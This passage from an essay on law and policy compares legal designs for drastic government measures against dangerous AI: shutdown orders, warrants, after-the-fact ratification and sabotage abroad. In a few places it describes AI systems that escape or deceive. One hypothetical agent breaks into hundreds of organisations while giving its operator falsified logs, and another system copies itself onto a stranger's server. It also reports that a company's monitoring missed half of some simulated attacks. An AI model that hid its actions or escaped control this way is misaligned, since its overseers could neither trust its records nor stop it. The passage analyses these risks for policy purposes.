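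A shutdown system might attract attackers. In the Commons debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), several MPs warned about hidden kill switches in Chinese-made equipment, and one recalled that Norway and Denmark had found such switches in hundreds of imported buses. A hostile state could use an AI shutdown power in the same way if it could forge a minister's direction or take over the mechanism behind it. The danger depends on the design. Companies can already switch off the models they host, so an order that a person at the company has to authenticate and carry out adds little risk. A remote switch in a government office would be faster but much more dangerous. The American bill relies on the company to act. Sobel's clause does too at first, but it would let officials turn systems off themselves if they suspected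 an offence.

Even a justified shutdown order could seriously harm people who depend on the model. Sobel told the Commons that almost all digital activity relies on data centres, which is a good reason to protect them but also to be wary of closing one. A single building may serve hospitals and banks that have nothing to do with the dangerous AI system. New clause 12 would let the minister switch off only that system, but would not require the minister to try this first. The American bill requires an order to be proportionate. It also tells the agency to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but does not explicitly tell the secretary to do so when giving an order. TechTarget (2026) advises companies to cover such interruptions in their contracts with AI suppliers. This would settle who pays, but would not keep a hospital's software running.

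Foreign users have no say in American orders against AI companies. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited the order against Anthropic when she asked how ministers would protect British public services from decisions made abroad. A better American statute would make such decisions more predictable, but an American secretary would still make them.

The objection about political misuse has grown stronger since August, when a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on June's secret letter, since users would learn of the order and a court could compare the secretary's determination with a statutory definition. But the definition is so broad that a hostile secretary could often find an incident that fits it. The secretary could also postpone the report to Congress, and would face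 no penalty for giving an order in bad faith. Only the company that received the order, not its customers, could go to the appeals court, and the company may prefer to negotiate.

Lieu and Moran also left the export control statute unchanged. If a future administration wanted to avoid the conditions in their bill, it could have the Commerce Department send another letter, much as President Trump chose the less restrictive of two statutes for his tariffs. Congress could prevent this by making the new procedure the only lawful way to order an American company to shut down a model.

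## Which design would better contain drastic measures against AI risk

A government that feared an AI system could do anything from switching it off for a weekend to bombing a data centre abroad. Few writers have applied Gross or Schmitt directly to this problem. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on AI, cites Schmitt in a note, along with the historian Timothy Snyder's warning that whoever can declare an exception by appealing to "some higher form of reasoning than that of the people" can change the regime. Most other writers on AI emergencies ask who should hold an off switch and whether it would work. Any comparison of the legal designs therefore has to rely largely on the older cases, which differ from AI in several ways.

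### What the public could know afterwards

Gross's model works only if the public can find out, once the danger has passed, whether the official was right. If the government shuts down an AI system that was about to attack the electricity grid, the power stays on, just as it would have if the system had been harmless, so the public can't tell from the outcome whether the shutdown was necessary.

Preventive military attacks leave the same doubt. In June 1981 Israel openly bombed the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq, and the United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the attack twelve days later. Many people came to believe the attack had kept Saddam Hussein from getting a nuclear bomb. Thirty years later the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that it had instead pushed him into starting a secret weapons programme.

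An AI model can be better evidence than a ruined reactor because, if the company preserves the weights, investigators can run the model again in a sealed environment and see what it does. This is a reason to prefer measures that leave the model intact. But investigators may not get all the evidence, since the company owns the weights and the records, and the government may classify its own intelligence. The records may also be false. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, imagine an AI agent that breaks into a few hundred organisations over several weeks while giving the firm that runs it falsified logs.

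### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an official who breaks the law to stop an AI system faces a penalty S unless the legislature or the voters ratify the act. They are 90% likely to ratify it if the threat was real and 20% likely if it was not. The expected penalty is then 0.1S for stopping a real threat and 0.8S for acting on a false alarm.

The official cannot be sure whether the threat is real. If he puts the probability that it is at *p*, he expects a penalty of (0.8 − 0.7*p*)S. An official who will accept an expected penalty of at most 0.45S therefore acts only when he is at least 50% sure. The risk of punishment deters him from acting on weak evidence, even though no judge reviews that evidence beforehand.

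Now suppose that the public cannot tell real threats from false alarms and ratifies half of the measures taken against each. The expected penalty is then 0.5S, however good the evidence is. The same official now never acts, even when he is certain, while a slightly bolder one who will accept an expected penalty of 0.55S always acts, however weak the evidence. A heavier penalty does not restore the screening, because it raises the expected penalty equally for justified and unjustified acts.

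Real cases would mostly fall between these two. If the truth came out one time in five and the public otherwise ratified half of all acts, the expected penalties would be 0.42S and 0.56S, a small difference. Party loyalty would reduce it further, judging by the experiments in which few voters deserted a candidate of their own party. Fear might also reduce it, because people who see at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity may readily forgive a false alarm. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which six in ten American adults saw such a risk.

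### What a judge's delay and errors cost

A warrant moves the screening to a judge, who sees the evidence before anyone acts. In another invented example, 20 of 100 alarms are real. The starting point is the bolder official, who acts on all 100 when the public cannot tell which are real.

| Who screens the alarms | Real threats stopped (of 20) | False alarms acted on (of 80) | Needless measures avoided per extra disaster |
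|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 80 | – |
| A judge who approves 90% of real cases and 20% of false ones, immediately | 18 | 16 | 32 |
| The same judge, when a third of the real threats strike before the ruling | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| A judge who approves 90% of both, with the same delay | 12 | 72 | 1 |

With the careful but slow judge, the country suffers eight more disasters and avoids 64 needless measures. The warrant is therefore worth having only if a disaster is less than eight times as bad as a needless measure. If the judge cannot tell real cases from false ones, the warrant leads to one more disaster for every needless measure it prevents. Errors in American surveillance applications suggest that a judge who hears only from the government could easily be unable to tell them apart.

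Where Gross's model works, its advantage is that an informed public would screen the alarms without any delay. Otherwise, a legislature can shorten the delay of getting a judge's approval by letting officials act first and apply within a day or so, as American wiretapping law does in emergencies. This suits a shutdown better than torture, because if the judge refuses, the company can switch the AI model back on, and its customers have lost only a day's service.

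### Who still has something to lose

The screening in Gross's model also depends on S, which has shrunk in the United States. In *Trump v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that prosecutors can never charge a former president for using powers that the Constitution gives to the president alone. For other official acts a former president has at least presumptive immunity, which a prosecutor can overcome only by showing that the charge would pose no danger of intruding on the functions of the executive branch. Judges may not consider the president's motives when they decide whether an act was official.

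A president who sent soldiers to seize a data centre without authority from Congress would probably get only presumptive immunity from prosecution, since the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. A prosecutor would still find the case hard to win. The Court barred damages suits against presidents over their official acts in 1982. Congress can still impeach a president, but the Senate has never convicted one, and a president in a second term cannot run for re-election.

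The ruling does not protect the president's subordinates, but the president can pardon them for federal crimes, even before they are charged. In December 1992 George H. W. Bush pardoned Caspar Weinberger, a former defense secretary, less than two weeks before his trial over the secret sale of arms to Iran. If officials in the worked example expect a pardon 80% of the time regardless of the facts, the penalties fall to 0.02S and 0.16S, and they have little reason to distinguish a strong case from a weak one.

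Damages suits like the one against Captain Little can now rarely be brought against federal officials. Since 1988 a statute has made the federal government the defendant when its employees commit ordinary civil wrongs in the course of their work. Victims can sometimes sue an official personally for violating the Constitution, but in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court left almost no room for new kinds of such suits. A company can still ask a judge to cancel an unlawful order, but that does not penalize the official who issued it.

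In the United States, the risk of prosecution falls mainly on people who act without the president's support. A federal scientist who leaked a secret safety report, or a state official who had a data centre cut off, could not count on a pardon, and presidents cannot pardon crimes under state law. The president, who has the most power to order a drastic measure, therefore has the least to fear from ordering it. Other countries expose their leaders to more legal risk, as Yoon's life sentence in South Korea shows.

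### When the disaster is extinction

If the disaster in the table is the end of humanity, no number of needless shutdowns seems to outweigh it, so an official can justify acting on every alarm. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, expects governments to exploit this reasoning. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the larger the fear, the easier it is to justify strong emergency powers, and that extinction is the largest fear. They call the result the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use an emergency to reassert their authority and hide it from scrutiny.

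Cremer and Kemp's best evidence is how the United States handled nuclear weapons. Because war might come suddenly, the president alone gained the power to order a nuclear attack. The government also built up unprecedented secrecy, which did little to stop other countries from getting the bomb but weakened democratic control of the armed forces. Cremer and Kemp draw on Elaine Scarry, the critic of torture warrants, who calls the arrangement a "thermonuclear monarchy".

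The US president's power to launch nuclear weapons is a better parallel for AI than Weimar, because the danger was real and the power has lasted some eighty years. It doesn't prove that governments always abuse such threats. Missiles can arrive within half an hour, so any procedure for answering an attack had to leave the decision to very few people. Lack of time is a weaker defense of the president's power to launch first, when there is time to consult Congress.

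Judges also find the argument hard to resist. In 1979 the American government asked Robert Warren, a federal judge, to stop a magazine called *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, although its author had used unclassified sources. Warren granted the injunction. He reasoned that wrongly refusing it could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", while wrongly granting it would only infringe the right to publish. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. A judge who weighs the two errors this way will approve nearly every application.

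Drastic measures carry risks of their own, including war and entrenched authoritarian rule, so the comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, also points out that there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds of an existential threat, so a figure such as 10% expresses someone's confidence, unlike the odds of a lottery. Those who give such figures could reply that officials must decide anyway and that a rough estimate is better than none. But a law can prevent the size of the threat from settling the matter. It can require evidence about a particular system, and it can rule out some measures whatever is at stake, as the German constitutional court ruled out shooting down airliners with innocent passengers on board.

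### Switching off, seizing, detaining and censoring

A brief shutdown suits a standing power well because the company can reverse it, the evidence survives, and a mistake mostly costs money. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, note that refineries and chemical plants routinely have emergency shutdown systems. Nobody has to break the law to use one. Breaking the law openly would add little here, and getting a warrant first could take too long. A sensible statute would let an official order a shutdown of a few days and require a judge or legislature to approve anything longer. The current American and British proposals lack this limit.

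If the company cannot or will not switch the system off, officials have less to rely on. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system fast enough, and that the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. Even a successful order might achieve little, because data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on backup power. Their analysis sets aside a civilisational emergency, in which people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Gross makes a similar assumption about emergencies, but he would also expect the officials to admit that they had broken the law.

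Seizing computing hardware takes longer and does more damage, so a warrant fits it better. Judges already approve searches and seizures, and an American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, normally for up to 14 days. Court approval works while the system runs in a few places. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down AI systems is relatively straightforward if they are confined to data centres but much harder if they have spread widely across personal computers. Officials might then have to seize computers from thousands of owners who had done nothing wrong, and no court could examine each case in time. This resembles Locke's example of the house next to a fire and is the strongest domestic case for Gross's model, provided the legislature compensates the owners afterwards.

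Detention is poorly suited to either emergency design. A government might want to hold an engineer who knows how to build a dangerous model, but the engineer will still know how next year, so there is no obvious date for release. Gross's model is no better suited to detention, as Lincoln's thousands of arrests showed. Ordinary criminal law, which requires a charge and a prompt hearing, is safer, although it will sometimes leave a dangerous person free.

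Censorship is different because publication can be irreversible. Once a company or a thief has put a model's weights on the internet, nobody can recall every copy, so any decision to block their release must come before then. A judge can briefly forbid the release of one file and let the publisher appeal quickly. A standing power to suppress dangerous information about AI would be much broader and could cover the government's critics. If an official blocked publication illegally, voters might never learn enough about the hidden material to judge the act.

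Research on existing emergency clauses supports keeping standing powers narrow. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali) collects 853 emergency declarations and classifies 115 of them, about 13%, as unlawful. Among emergencies declared in response to domestic events, unlawful ones were more common in countries whose constitutions allow emergencies on more grounds, even though governments there should have less need to break the rules. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found a similar association with permissive clauses during the pandemic, when unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies. Neither result proves that broad clauses cause abuse, but both are reasons not to assume that a well-established democracy will use a broad AI power lawfully.

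Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos are more hopeful and have argued that governments can use emergency powers for good ends. In response, Schmidt and Kimbrell accused them in *Unlawful Actions for Good* of excusing illegality in a good cause. Chachko and Linos replied in Notice & Comment that they propose a test for courts in stable democracies, where judges actively review the measures and sunset clauses limit them. A power to stop AI systems could meet those conditions, but only if the legislature writes them in. Frazier (2026) warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that fear of AI may make officials' use of emergency powers seem normal before any emergency has happened.

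### Companies that act on their own

In many AI emergencies, the developer will act before any official does. A company that withdraws its own model usually breaks no law and at most breaches a contract, so it needs neither legal authorization beforehand nor forgiveness afterwards. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that at OpenAI, the 30-minute check on a safety alert ends in a pause unless staff find a false alarm. This rule is sensible because a pause is easy to reverse, and a company can adopt it without waiting for a statute.

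The larger worry is a company that fails to act, because it has noticed nothing or would lose money. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, and Axios reports that half were never caught and only eight were caught every time. Those attacks were designed for the test, so the figures may not describe ordinary use. Neither Gross nor Dershowitz offers much help when a company privately decides to leave a system running, because nobody has broken a law or applied for permission. Legislators could require companies to report serious alarms and preserve the records. They could also protect a company from its customers' claims if it shuts a model down in good faith.

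Gross's model is relevant if a company breaks the law to stop its own AI system. Suppose the system has copied itself onto a stranger's server, and the company's engineers break into the server to delete the copy, which would normally be a crime in the United States. They could confess, and a prosecutor, a jury or the president could forgive them. But the public would have reason to be suspicious, because deleting the copy might also destroy evidence of the company's negligence.

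### Sabotage and attacks abroad

A domestic judge's warrant does not make an attack on a foreign data centre lawful in the country where it happens, and the people it hurts cannot vote in the attacking country's elections. Westbrook (2019), in *Legality and Morality in International Law*, adapts Gross's model to this situation by replacing the public with other governments. Her example is the missile strikes on Syria by the United States in April 2017, and by the United States, Britain and France a year later, after reported chemical attacks on civilians. Most international lawyers thought the strikes were illegal because the Security Council had not authorised them and they were not self-defence.

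The day after the 2017 strike, ten states endorsed it at the Security Council. In 2018, according to Westbrook's lists, 33 states besides the attackers expressed political support, 23 took no side and 12 called the strikes unlawful. Most supporters said nothing about the law. She thinks they forgave an exceptional act without creating a new rule that would permit the next one.

The reading is plausible for the supporters, but Gross asks those who break the law to admit it, and none of the three attacking governments did. Britain maintained that the 2018 strikes were lawful. The three also had little to fear, since each can veto a Security Council resolution and many of the states judging them were allies. Westbrook acknowledges the danger of having only judgment after the event to check a powerful state. She answers that states already break the rules on force, and that it is better for them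 to admit it than to stretch the law.

Attacks to prevent dangerous AI would be harder to judge, because there would be no victims yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that a country's decision to develop a technology that could destroy the biosphere should count as aggression and could justify a pre-emptive strike. Cremer and Kemp think such recommendations could help bring about the disasters they are meant to prevent.

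Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, made a related proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rival states to sabotage any country that tries to gain dominance through AI, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hope the threat will deter countries from trying.

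Deterrence of this kind fits badly with Gross's model. A rival has to know about the threat in advance, so sabotage becomes a standing policy, while Gross would allow illegality only as an exception. Covert attacks also depend on secrecy, which conflicts with the openness Gross requires. The United States and Israel are widely held responsible for Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme around 2010, but neither has officially admitted it. Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that if deterrence succeeds, there is no attack to confess. But if it fails, the attacker would have to prove how close its rival was to a dangerous system, probably by revealing its spies.

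American law puts some domestic control on covert action. The president must sign a written finding for each operation and report it to the intelligence committees in Congress, normally before it begins. This gives a few legislators a named person to hold responsible, much as Dershowitz later proposed for torture, but the public usually learns nothing. An open attack on another country's data centres deserves a stricter rule, especially if that country has nuclear weapons. A false alarm could then start a war as terrible as the disaster the attack was meant to prevent. In the worked example, even the slow judge is worth having if a needless measure would do that much harm. Congress would have good reason to insist on a vote before any such attack.
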